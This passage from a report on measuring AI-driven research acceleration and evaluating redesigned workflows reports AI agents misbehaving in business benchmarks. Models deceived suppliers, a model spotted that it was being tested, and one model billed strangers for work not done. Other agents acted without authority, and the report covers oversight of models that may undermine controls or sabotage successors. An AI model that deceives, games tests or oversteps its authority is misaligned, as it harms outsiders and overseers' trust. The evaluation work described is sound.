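| 2 times | 1.21 | 14× |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 27× |
| 9 times | 2 | 81× |

Doubling researchers' productivity therefore raises the pace of progress by only about a fifth. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, because some readers of version 3.0 thought it might refer to productivity.

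The difference matters when interpreting companies' productivity figures. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if Kwa is right, a twofold gain in productivity would fall far short of doubling the pace of progress.

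Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a bolder claim. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into each hour. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. Even with it, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast.

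Cotra estimates that the required gain is about tenfold, slightly more than the table's ninefold, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report gains of about 12-fold. However, the square root is a simplifying assumption, and if experiments matter more than labour, the required gain would be much larger.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

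OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. It requires the company to tighten its security at the "High" level, and to stop developing the model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also had two thresholds, one based on jobs and the other on the pace of progress.

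| Threshold | Job test | Pace test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | An AI agent that is better than human research scientists | AI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
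| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it speeds up research as much as hiring an extra engineer for every researcher would. The threshold uses a job to describe a speed-up, and a model can reach it without anyone losing a job. But it is hard to measure, because OpenAI has never hired an extra engineer for every researcher and so does not know how much that would have helped.

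For the Critical threshold, OpenAI calls the job test a leading indicator and the pace test a lagging one. The lag could be long. If "several months" means three, a company working at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of progress before it met the test. A fivefold pace is also much harder to reach than Anthropic's doubling. In the simple model above, researchers would have to work 81 times as fast.

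The job test can in principle give an earlier warning, but the evidence for it can be indirect, as it was when METR had to judge GPT-5.6 Sol without a reliable time-horizon estimate.

OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, but by August the company had decided to rewrite it. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it did so because its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Both events concern hacking, so the new rules may not settle how to measure automated research. In late September the company was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases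 for frontier AI training*.

### What agents do in OpenAI's research

OpenAI also names its public goals for automated research after jobs. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

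The AI intern still needs a lot of direction. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. Whether such a system meets a job threshold can therefore depend on how the threshold is worded. OpenAI could reach its goal with a system that needs help, because real interns need help too, but the same system would not *fully* automate entry-level research.

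OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which is modelled on O\*NET. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building and running experiments, to analysing and communicating results. Between January and August, agents did more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny part of their output.

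Some of the gains from AI agents would not show up in a test of whether AI can replace a researcher. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. As agents got better at fixing these problems, fewer people came, and one team ended its sessions and worked on other improvements instead. Researchers presumably wait less for help, and the support team has more time, but neither has been replaced.

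A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

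Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week watching training runs, and agents take over 79% of that work. If spotting the agents' failures takes no time, the researcher gets back 7.9 hours and can do about 25% more in a week. The agents would still not meet a threshold based on replacing whole jobs, because they would fail most of the inference coding and a person would have to do it.

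Such gains are limited because, as OpenAI points out, the tasks that AI does worst take up a growing share of researchers' time. If AI removes a share *s* of the staff's work, the staff can work at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. The ninefold speed-up that doubles the overall pace would require *s* to be 8/9, or about 89%. On these assumptions, AI would meet Anthropic's pace test while people still did a ninth of the work, but would meet its job test only when they did none. AI may also do useful work that nobody had time for before, such as running ten versions of an experiment instead of one. The pace could then double while people still did more than a ninth of their old work.

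OpenAI's activity figures are poor measures of progress. By mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured running time, and an agent can run without finding anything useful. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period, so it cannot credit the agents with the whole increase.

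### Has the pace at Anthropic doubled?

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report whose section on automated research relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

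METR later found evidence that a speed-up had already begun. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, and it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. METR used Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmark results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

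The answer also depends on the choice of models. The figure fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

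METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

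Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the pace threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The wording of Anthropic's policy allows both views, because it compares the current pace both with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much and with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. Suppose the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The pace without AI would then be 1.2, so the current pace is double the past pace but only 1.67 times the pace without AI. METR's figures are too rough to rule out a near doubling on the second comparison as well, since a true pace of 2.5 with the same 80% share would be 1.92 times the pace without AI (2.5/1.3).

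The last condition, that the acceleration seems likely to continue, may be easier to meet. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one.

This case shows how late a pace test can detect acceleration. If METR is right, Anthropic made about two years' progress in the year before the assessment came out. The policy lets the company act on an expected doubling, but a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's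 early warning threshold.

### The choice between early and late warnings

An evaluator can test a single model on a junior researcher's tasks before the company releases it, or even before staff use it widely. Measuring the pace of progress requires months of results from a whole company, so an entry-level job threshold can give a much earlier warning, even if the model ends up speeding up research very little.

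But a job threshold covers only one route to faster progress. A company might also speed up its research with hundreds of agents whose work resembles no researcher's job, or with tools that make its existing staff much faster. A pace threshold would in principle cover both, because it does not depend on how the company organises the work. It is the closest thing in these safety rules to a test of redesigned work.

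A threshold based on the pace of progress can still miss a large change if something else slows down. Suppose AI makes researchers nine times as fast, so that algorithms improve 27-fold in a year, but computing power stops growing. Total growth would be 27-fold instead of 81-fold. That is only one and a half times the old pace, even though AI would be doing most of the research. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that a similar case would not count as crossing the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, because progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. That reasoning is fair for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement.

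A company in that position would still depend heavily on AI for its research, and a model with hidden goals could sabotage its successors. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this danger, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. This threshold doesn't refer to jobs or to the pace of progress. An evaluator can check whether a company meets it by looking at what the company's models are connected to and how closely people monitor them.

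The pace is also getting harder to measure because models are outgrowing many of the scales used to compare them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity does not depend on a list of jobs or tasks, so models are less likely to outgrow it. However, training by trial and error can make a model better at research without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity alone could miss an important kind of progress.

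How early a threshold should be depends on what the company must do when a model crosses it. False alarms are tolerable if the response is tighter security or closer investigation, but a company will demand stronger evidence before it stops development. OpenAI's two levels roughly follow this logic. A model that acts as a good assistant triggers security measures, and only full automation triggers a halt.

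Anthropic's single threshold fits it less well. Crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory if the public risk report leaves out important information. It also obliges Anthropic to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors or they can all make such a case. Many of the responses are therefore mild enough to justify triggering them before the pace of progress doubles or AI could replace the whole staff. OpenAI already collects figures that could serve as an earlier trigger, such as the share of research tasks that agents finish without help. A threshold based on that share would not require anyone to decide what counts as a junior researcher's job. It would have to be set separately for different kinds of task, because an average of 46% can hide that agents already monitor training runs well but usually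 get inference code wrong.

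## Can a redesigned workflow be evaluated, and what must be measured?

A tester can measure a whole company by its pace of progress, however it organises its research. For a smaller piece of work, such as paying invoices, the tester can run several versions of the workflow and compare them. The comparison is fair only if each version has the same goal, budget and constraints.

### One goal, three arrangements

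For the supplier's invoice, the goal is to pay the right amount, on time, for goods that arrived. The budget covers wages, software and AI. The constraints might be that nobody can both approve a payment and send it, and that staff must telephone a supplier before changing its bank details. The tester then compares three "arms", or versions of the work, on similar invoices over the same period:

- People do the work as they do now.
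- AI takes over the clerks' tasks, while the steps, hand-offs and checks stay the same.
- Designers rebuild the process around the same AI model.

Comparing the clerks with AI doing their jobs gives roughly the result of a role-based test. Comparing AI doing the clerks' jobs with the same model in the rebuilt process gives the value of the redesign. Some of that value may not depend on AI. Ford, for example, eliminated most of its invoice matching with an ordinary database. Measuring how much does depend on AI requires a fourth arm, in which people or conventional software run the rebuilt process.

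It makes sense to randomly assign whole suppliers, rather than single invoices, to the arms, because a supplier can't easily follow two billing procedures at once. The existing process should also be well run, since almost any redesign would outperform a badly run one.

In a made-up example, a company handles 1,000 invoices a month, and clerks spend 12 minutes on each, or 200 hours in all. If the company adds AI to the existing job, the AI prepares every payment and a clerk checks each one for five minutes, which takes clerks about 83 hours. If the company redesigns the process, software compares orders with deliveries, AI resolves most of the mismatches, and clerks spend 12 minutes on each of the 50 hardest cases, or 10 hours in all.

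The rebuilt process takes the clerks a twentieth of the time they originally spent. But it sends 950 payments a month that no person has looked at, so the hours saved alone are a poor basis for choosing it.

### What to measure

| Measure | What a tester could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Quality: the share of suppliers paid correctly and on time | A process can be fast because it pays bills it should question |
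| Total cost, including AI, software and design work | Spending on AI can exceed the wages it saves |
| Elapsed time from delivery to payment | An invoice can need one minute of work and wait nine days for approval |
| Human minutes, recorded by step and by person | Time saved in one office can reappear as checking, or as work for suppliers |
| Steps whose output nobody reviews | Two processes with equal error counts can differ in how far a new kind of error would spread |
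| Errors left after review | Errors that a reviewer catches cost time, while the others reach suppliers |
| Worst batch | An average can hide one disastrous month |
| Recovery: the time to notice, stop and correct a fault | A fault that runs for a month costs far more than one that runs for a day |

Testers should judge quality by the end result, because the arms don't share steps. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, sorts evaluations by what the tester inspects, which can be an answer, a file, the state of a computer system or a whole workflow. Inspecting the payment database would apply the same test to every arm. The survey adds that such a check must also catch unintended changes and broken rules. A process could pay one supplier correctly but overwrite another's address.

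A rebuilt process can still have a human baseline if people have done the same work in another way. People have paid invoices, so the tester can judge their payments by the same standard as those made by the new process, even though nobody has done the AI's part of it. For work that people have never done in any form, the tester would need an agreed minimum standard or an earlier version of the process for comparison.

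The record of human minutes must include time spent checking and repairing the AI's work. In the study of freelancers by Wang and colleagues, those who handed whole tasks to AI were slower because they spent so long verifying and debugging. The record should also cover people outside the company, because making suppliers type their own invoices into a website reduces the clerks' hours but adds to the suppliers'.

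An evaluation should count the hours spent on redesign because they can take a long time to recover. If the redesign takes 600 hours and saves 73 hours a month compared with using AI in the clerks' existing jobs, the company needs more than eight months to recover that time. A new AI model might justify another redesign before then.

### The month when a rule goes wrong

Suppose the clerks make 10 errors a month, scattered among unrelated invoices, and AI in their jobs also makes 10. The rebuilt process usually makes only 2. But in one month in 20, a faulty rule spoils another 200 payments, so its long-run average is

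2 + 200/20 = 12 errors a month.

A one-month test has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The tester would then report that the rebuilt process makes a fifth as many errors as the clerks, when over the years it makes 20% more. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad month, the tester needs *n* months, where

1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 0.95.

The smallest *n* that works is 59 months, or almost five years. That is too long to wait, so the tester has to simulate the months, for example by altering and replaying old invoices. 59 clean months would justify only 95% confidence that bad months are rarer than about one in 20. The same confidence that they are rarer than one in 100 would require 299 clean months.

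Simulating months of work reveals a fault only if the simulation includes whatever triggers it. If a rule fails when a supplier changes its invoice layout, and the replayed invoices all use the old layout, thousands of simulated months will not reveal the failure. Testers can deliberately introduce problems, such as a new layout, a duplicate delivery or a database that stops responding. This shows how the process handles such problems, but not how often they occur.

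Even knowing this, a company could sensibly choose the rebuilt process. Each month it saves 190 hours compared with the clerks and makes two more errors on average, so it is worthwhile if an error costs less than 95 hours of work. However, 200 errors in one month may do more harm than the same number spread over years. If the faulty rule pays 200 invoices twice and they average $2,000 each, the company overpays by about $400,000 in a month. Ten scattered double payments would leave it short by $20,000 until the suppliers returned the money.

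Recovery could be easier or harder than after ordinary mistakes. One faulty rule leaves a pattern, so software may be able to list every affected payment in minutes, whereas a clerk has to find scattered errors one at a time. But if each correction takes an hour of negotiation with a supplier, the bad month creates about 200 hours of work for a company that now has staff for 10 hours. The tester can plant a faulty rule without telling the staff and time how long they take to notice it, stop it and correct the payments.

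Measuring recovery can also improve the design. Suppose a clerk checks 20 random payments at the end of every week. In a bad month about one payment in five is wrong, so the first week's sample has a 99% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>). If the company then switches off the rule, it has about 50 extra errors to correct instead of 200, and the long-run average falls from 12 errors a month to 4.5. At five minutes each, the checks add about seven hours a month. The revised process would still need far less human time and make fewer errors than either of the other two arms.

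### Which redesign to test

A tester needs only one working redesign of a process to show that at least that much is possible. Critics can fairly object that the tester will never find the best of the countless ways a company could rebuild the process, but this only means that more may be possible than the test shows. Failing to find a working redesign is much weaker evidence that none exists, and how weak depends on how hard the designers looked.

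Along with the result, a tester should report how many workflow designs the team tried, how many hours it spent and how much computing it used. It would also help to publish the best result after one, five and 20 designs. If the results were still improving when the budget ran out, a longer search would probably have found something better. Giving two teams the same budget would show how much the results depend on the designers.

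A fair comparison requires similar effort in setting up the AI for the existing jobs and for the redesigned workflow. If engineers spend a month refining the redesigned workflow and an afternoon writing instructions for an AI doing a clerk's existing job, the comparison partly measures that difference in effort.

Trying many designs also risks overfitting, which means choosing a design that suits the test invoices by luck. Suppose 20 designs would each average 10 errors a month, and the tester tries each on one month of invoices. By chance, the best of the 20 will typically make only four or five errors, but on new invoices it will make about 10. The designers should therefore practise on one set of invoices, and the tester should score the chosen design on another set that the designers have never seen.

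An evaluator assessing danger would look for workflows that fit an attacker's money, skills and access instead of a company's rules. The evaluator would need to try more than one arrangement of agents, because the sepsis teams and cheating agents in earlier experiments behaved very differently from single agents. If a red team gives up after two days, its failure is weak evidence that an attacker with six months would also fail.

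### Benchmarks that simulate an organisation

Some researchers want benchmarks to cover whole organisations. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, proposes tests of realistic sequences of work and of several agents in different roles, such as workers whose output a managing agent checks. The tests would measure how often the agents finish, the quality of their work, the kinds of errors they make, the oversight they require and the cost.

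Lee wants people who know the work to lead the design, and cites SWE-bench, a programming benchmark whose tasks working engineers recognise as genuine. That standard is harder to apply to a redesigned workflow, because nobody has worked in it. An accountant can judge whether the suppliers received the right amounts and whether a constraint is realistic, but has no experience of what the new steps should look like.

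Most existing benchmarks leave out the organisation around a task. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 522 prominent benchmarks by whether they include any of six organisational conditions, such as information held by several people or limits on who may decide. Developers claim to include at least one of these conditions in only 118 of the benchmarks (23%). The share has risen from one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to a third of those published in 2026.

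Barres and colleagues give the example of an employee who has to work out other employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread among a handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant and former staff, and some conflict. They would also score whether the agent respected other people's authority and confidences, and whether it created delays or extra work for them. These would be useful additions to the invoice test. However, their framework takes the division of work as given, so it covers AI in existing jobs but not a company that stores every start date in one database.

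*CoworkerBench* (2026) has the same limit, though its setting is unusually realistic. An agent holds one position in a simulated organisation for a working day, and work arrives by email, chat and calendar. The benchmark has 100 tasks in 60 occupations, with 482 coworkers played by AI agents and 566 checks on what the agent must or must not do. The average agent outperformed professionals in the same position on everything except discretion, where it did no better. Agents often made decisions, made promises or shared information without the authority to do so.

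The benchmark's researchers also asked five AI models to grade the work without seeing the list of checks. Four of them missed more than half the failed runs. A company that replaces its human reviewers with a general-purpose AI reviewer could have the same problem, and so could a tester who uses AI to count errors without specifying what counts as one.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) compares four ways of organising agents on the same tasks: one agent working alone; a sequence of agents that plan, solve, review and combine; a group with a shared memory; and a system that picks a structure to suit each task. For every action, the researchers recorded the agent's role, the hand-offs, the delay and the result of any check. A three-arm test would need much the same records. But a computer can score the tasks, which include repairing software and answering questions about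 long documents, so the results may not carry over to work whose quality only a customer or colleague can judge.

### Businesses run by AI

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, sets only the goal in *Vending-Bench 2* and leaves most of the process to the agent. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, and GPT-6 Astra leads with about $15,500. Andon Labs ranks the models against each other, so the balance doesn't show whether a person would have made more.

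Five one-year runs come to 60 simulated months, about the same as the 59 in the invoice example. That would be enough if faults occurred independently each month. But an agent keeps its notes and suppliers from one month to the next, so a bad habit may depend on a choice it made in the first week. If one run in 20 goes wrong in this way, there is only a 23% chance that at least one of the five runs will show the problem.

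The balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. They were told that only the final balance counted, so the deception resulted partly from leaving honesty out of the constraints. A tester could disqualify any run with a fraudulent transaction, just as they could disqualify a payment to an unconfirmed account in the invoice test.

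Newer models also recognise that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 realised it was in a test and recalled details from the paper about how the simulation determines sales. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and finished twelfth. Its score may understate how well it would run a real vending machine. In a test of honesty, the same awareness could make a model look more honest than it is.

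Real businesses avoid some of these problems. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. For a second phase, Anthropic appointed another agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive to set goals and approve strategy. Direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, The Decoder reports, though it calls the overall results mixed. The two phases allow a comparison between two ways of organising AI work, but Anthropic ran them one after the other, so anything else that changed between them could have affected the results. Fewer discounts also don't show that the shop did better, because a shop can give less away and still lose customers.

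*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs went from one vending machine to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. Its San Francisco shop opened in April 2026. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) reports that a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries, and that the shop's AI interviewed and hired two full-time workers. A single shop has no control group, although Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) calls the project a controlled experiment. Andon Labs would need similar shops under human managers to learn whether the AI's way of running a shop is any good.

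Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, gives agents even more freedom. Three models each invented and ran five real businesses, with products such as funeral programmes and messages from Santa. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a web browser and the ability to create further agents. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and make refunds easy.

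| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Every business lost money, and the model that sold nothing came first. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, though Andon Labs attributed this more to pessimism than to data. Astra was right in this test, because an idle business would have lost nothing and beaten all 15. The invoice test does not reward inactivity, because its goal includes an amount of work. A process that pays nobody would make no wrong payments but would record 1,000 failures.

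Seventy-seven hours is also very short for a new business, which may spend on advertising before its first customer arrives. Five businesses per model are too few for a firm ranking. Half of Claude's total loss came from one business, the funeral programmes.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar experiment with far fewer rules. Seven models each received $300 and a computer, and had 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, but sent 2,797 spam emails and invoiced strangers for $12,431. One model, Qwen 3.8, billed almost all of that amount, for work it had not done. The lab cancelled the invoices immediately. Profit does not capture the effect on the people who were billed, so a tester has to measure harm to outsiders separately.

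The agents spent $360 on transactions, while running the models cost about $2,800, so counting only the transactions would miss nearly nine-tenths of the total cost.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some of the most important redesigned workflows are already in use inside AI companies, where outsiders can't see them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, for many risks, a company's rules and safeguards matter as much as the model itself. For example, an evaluator who receives a finished model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere staff use the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also points out that the Hugging Face break-in began long before a final test could have caught it.

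In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes but can require some redactions.

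OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating.

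NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to set up the programme.

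Evaluators with this kind of access could fill in several rows of the table of measures. They could identify which steps nobody reviews, find out how employees spend their time, and measure how long the company takes to stop a misbehaving agent. They would struggle to tell what the redesign had achieved, because they would see only the current organisation and have no comparison group. A company could help by randomly assigning some routine projects to its old workflow. METR's trials suggest this will be difficult, since many of the participating software developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

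Access also has limits even when a company cooperates. To estimate Anthropic's pace of progress, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. It still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, Lorica notes. METR did keep the right to reveal when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence.

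### Keeping the test affordable and current

METR's assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work, and it compared Anthropic only with its own past. A three-arm test could take more work, because somebody has to design and run a new process as well as measure it. Simulation also takes substantial compute. An agent in *Vending-Bench 2* produces 60 to 100 million tokens in a single run, so five runs produce 300 to 500 million.

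Testers can save money by working in stages. They can replay old invoices through many designs, plant faults in the few that do well, and let only the best one handle real payments, at first with a limit on each payment. AI can also write test cases cheaply. Somerstep and colleagues used one AI model to generate almost 5,000 workplace scenarios. But the same model acted as the worker, the user and the tools in their tests, so the scenarios may leave out situations it handles badly. Adding real invoices and faults from past incidents would help.

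Full three-arm tests make most sense where a mistake would be expensive or many firms use nearly the same process. A company that wants to know whether AI can draft its newsletter can simply try it.

The results will also go out of date as models improve. The goal, the constraints and the planted faults can last much longer, so testers can reuse them to test new models. They would have to replace some of the invoices each time and keep the new ones private, because a model may have seen the old ones in training. Lee recommends numbering the versions of test sets, which would help readers tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test.

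The redesigned workflow also needs updating, since the best design for one model may not suit the next. To separate the new model's effect from the redesign's, a tester can first run the new model in the old design. Suppose the new model reduces human time from 10 hours a month to 8 in the old design, and a new design then reduces it to 3. The model alone saved two hours and the redesign another five. Running the new design with the old model would show whether the five-hour saving depends on the new model.
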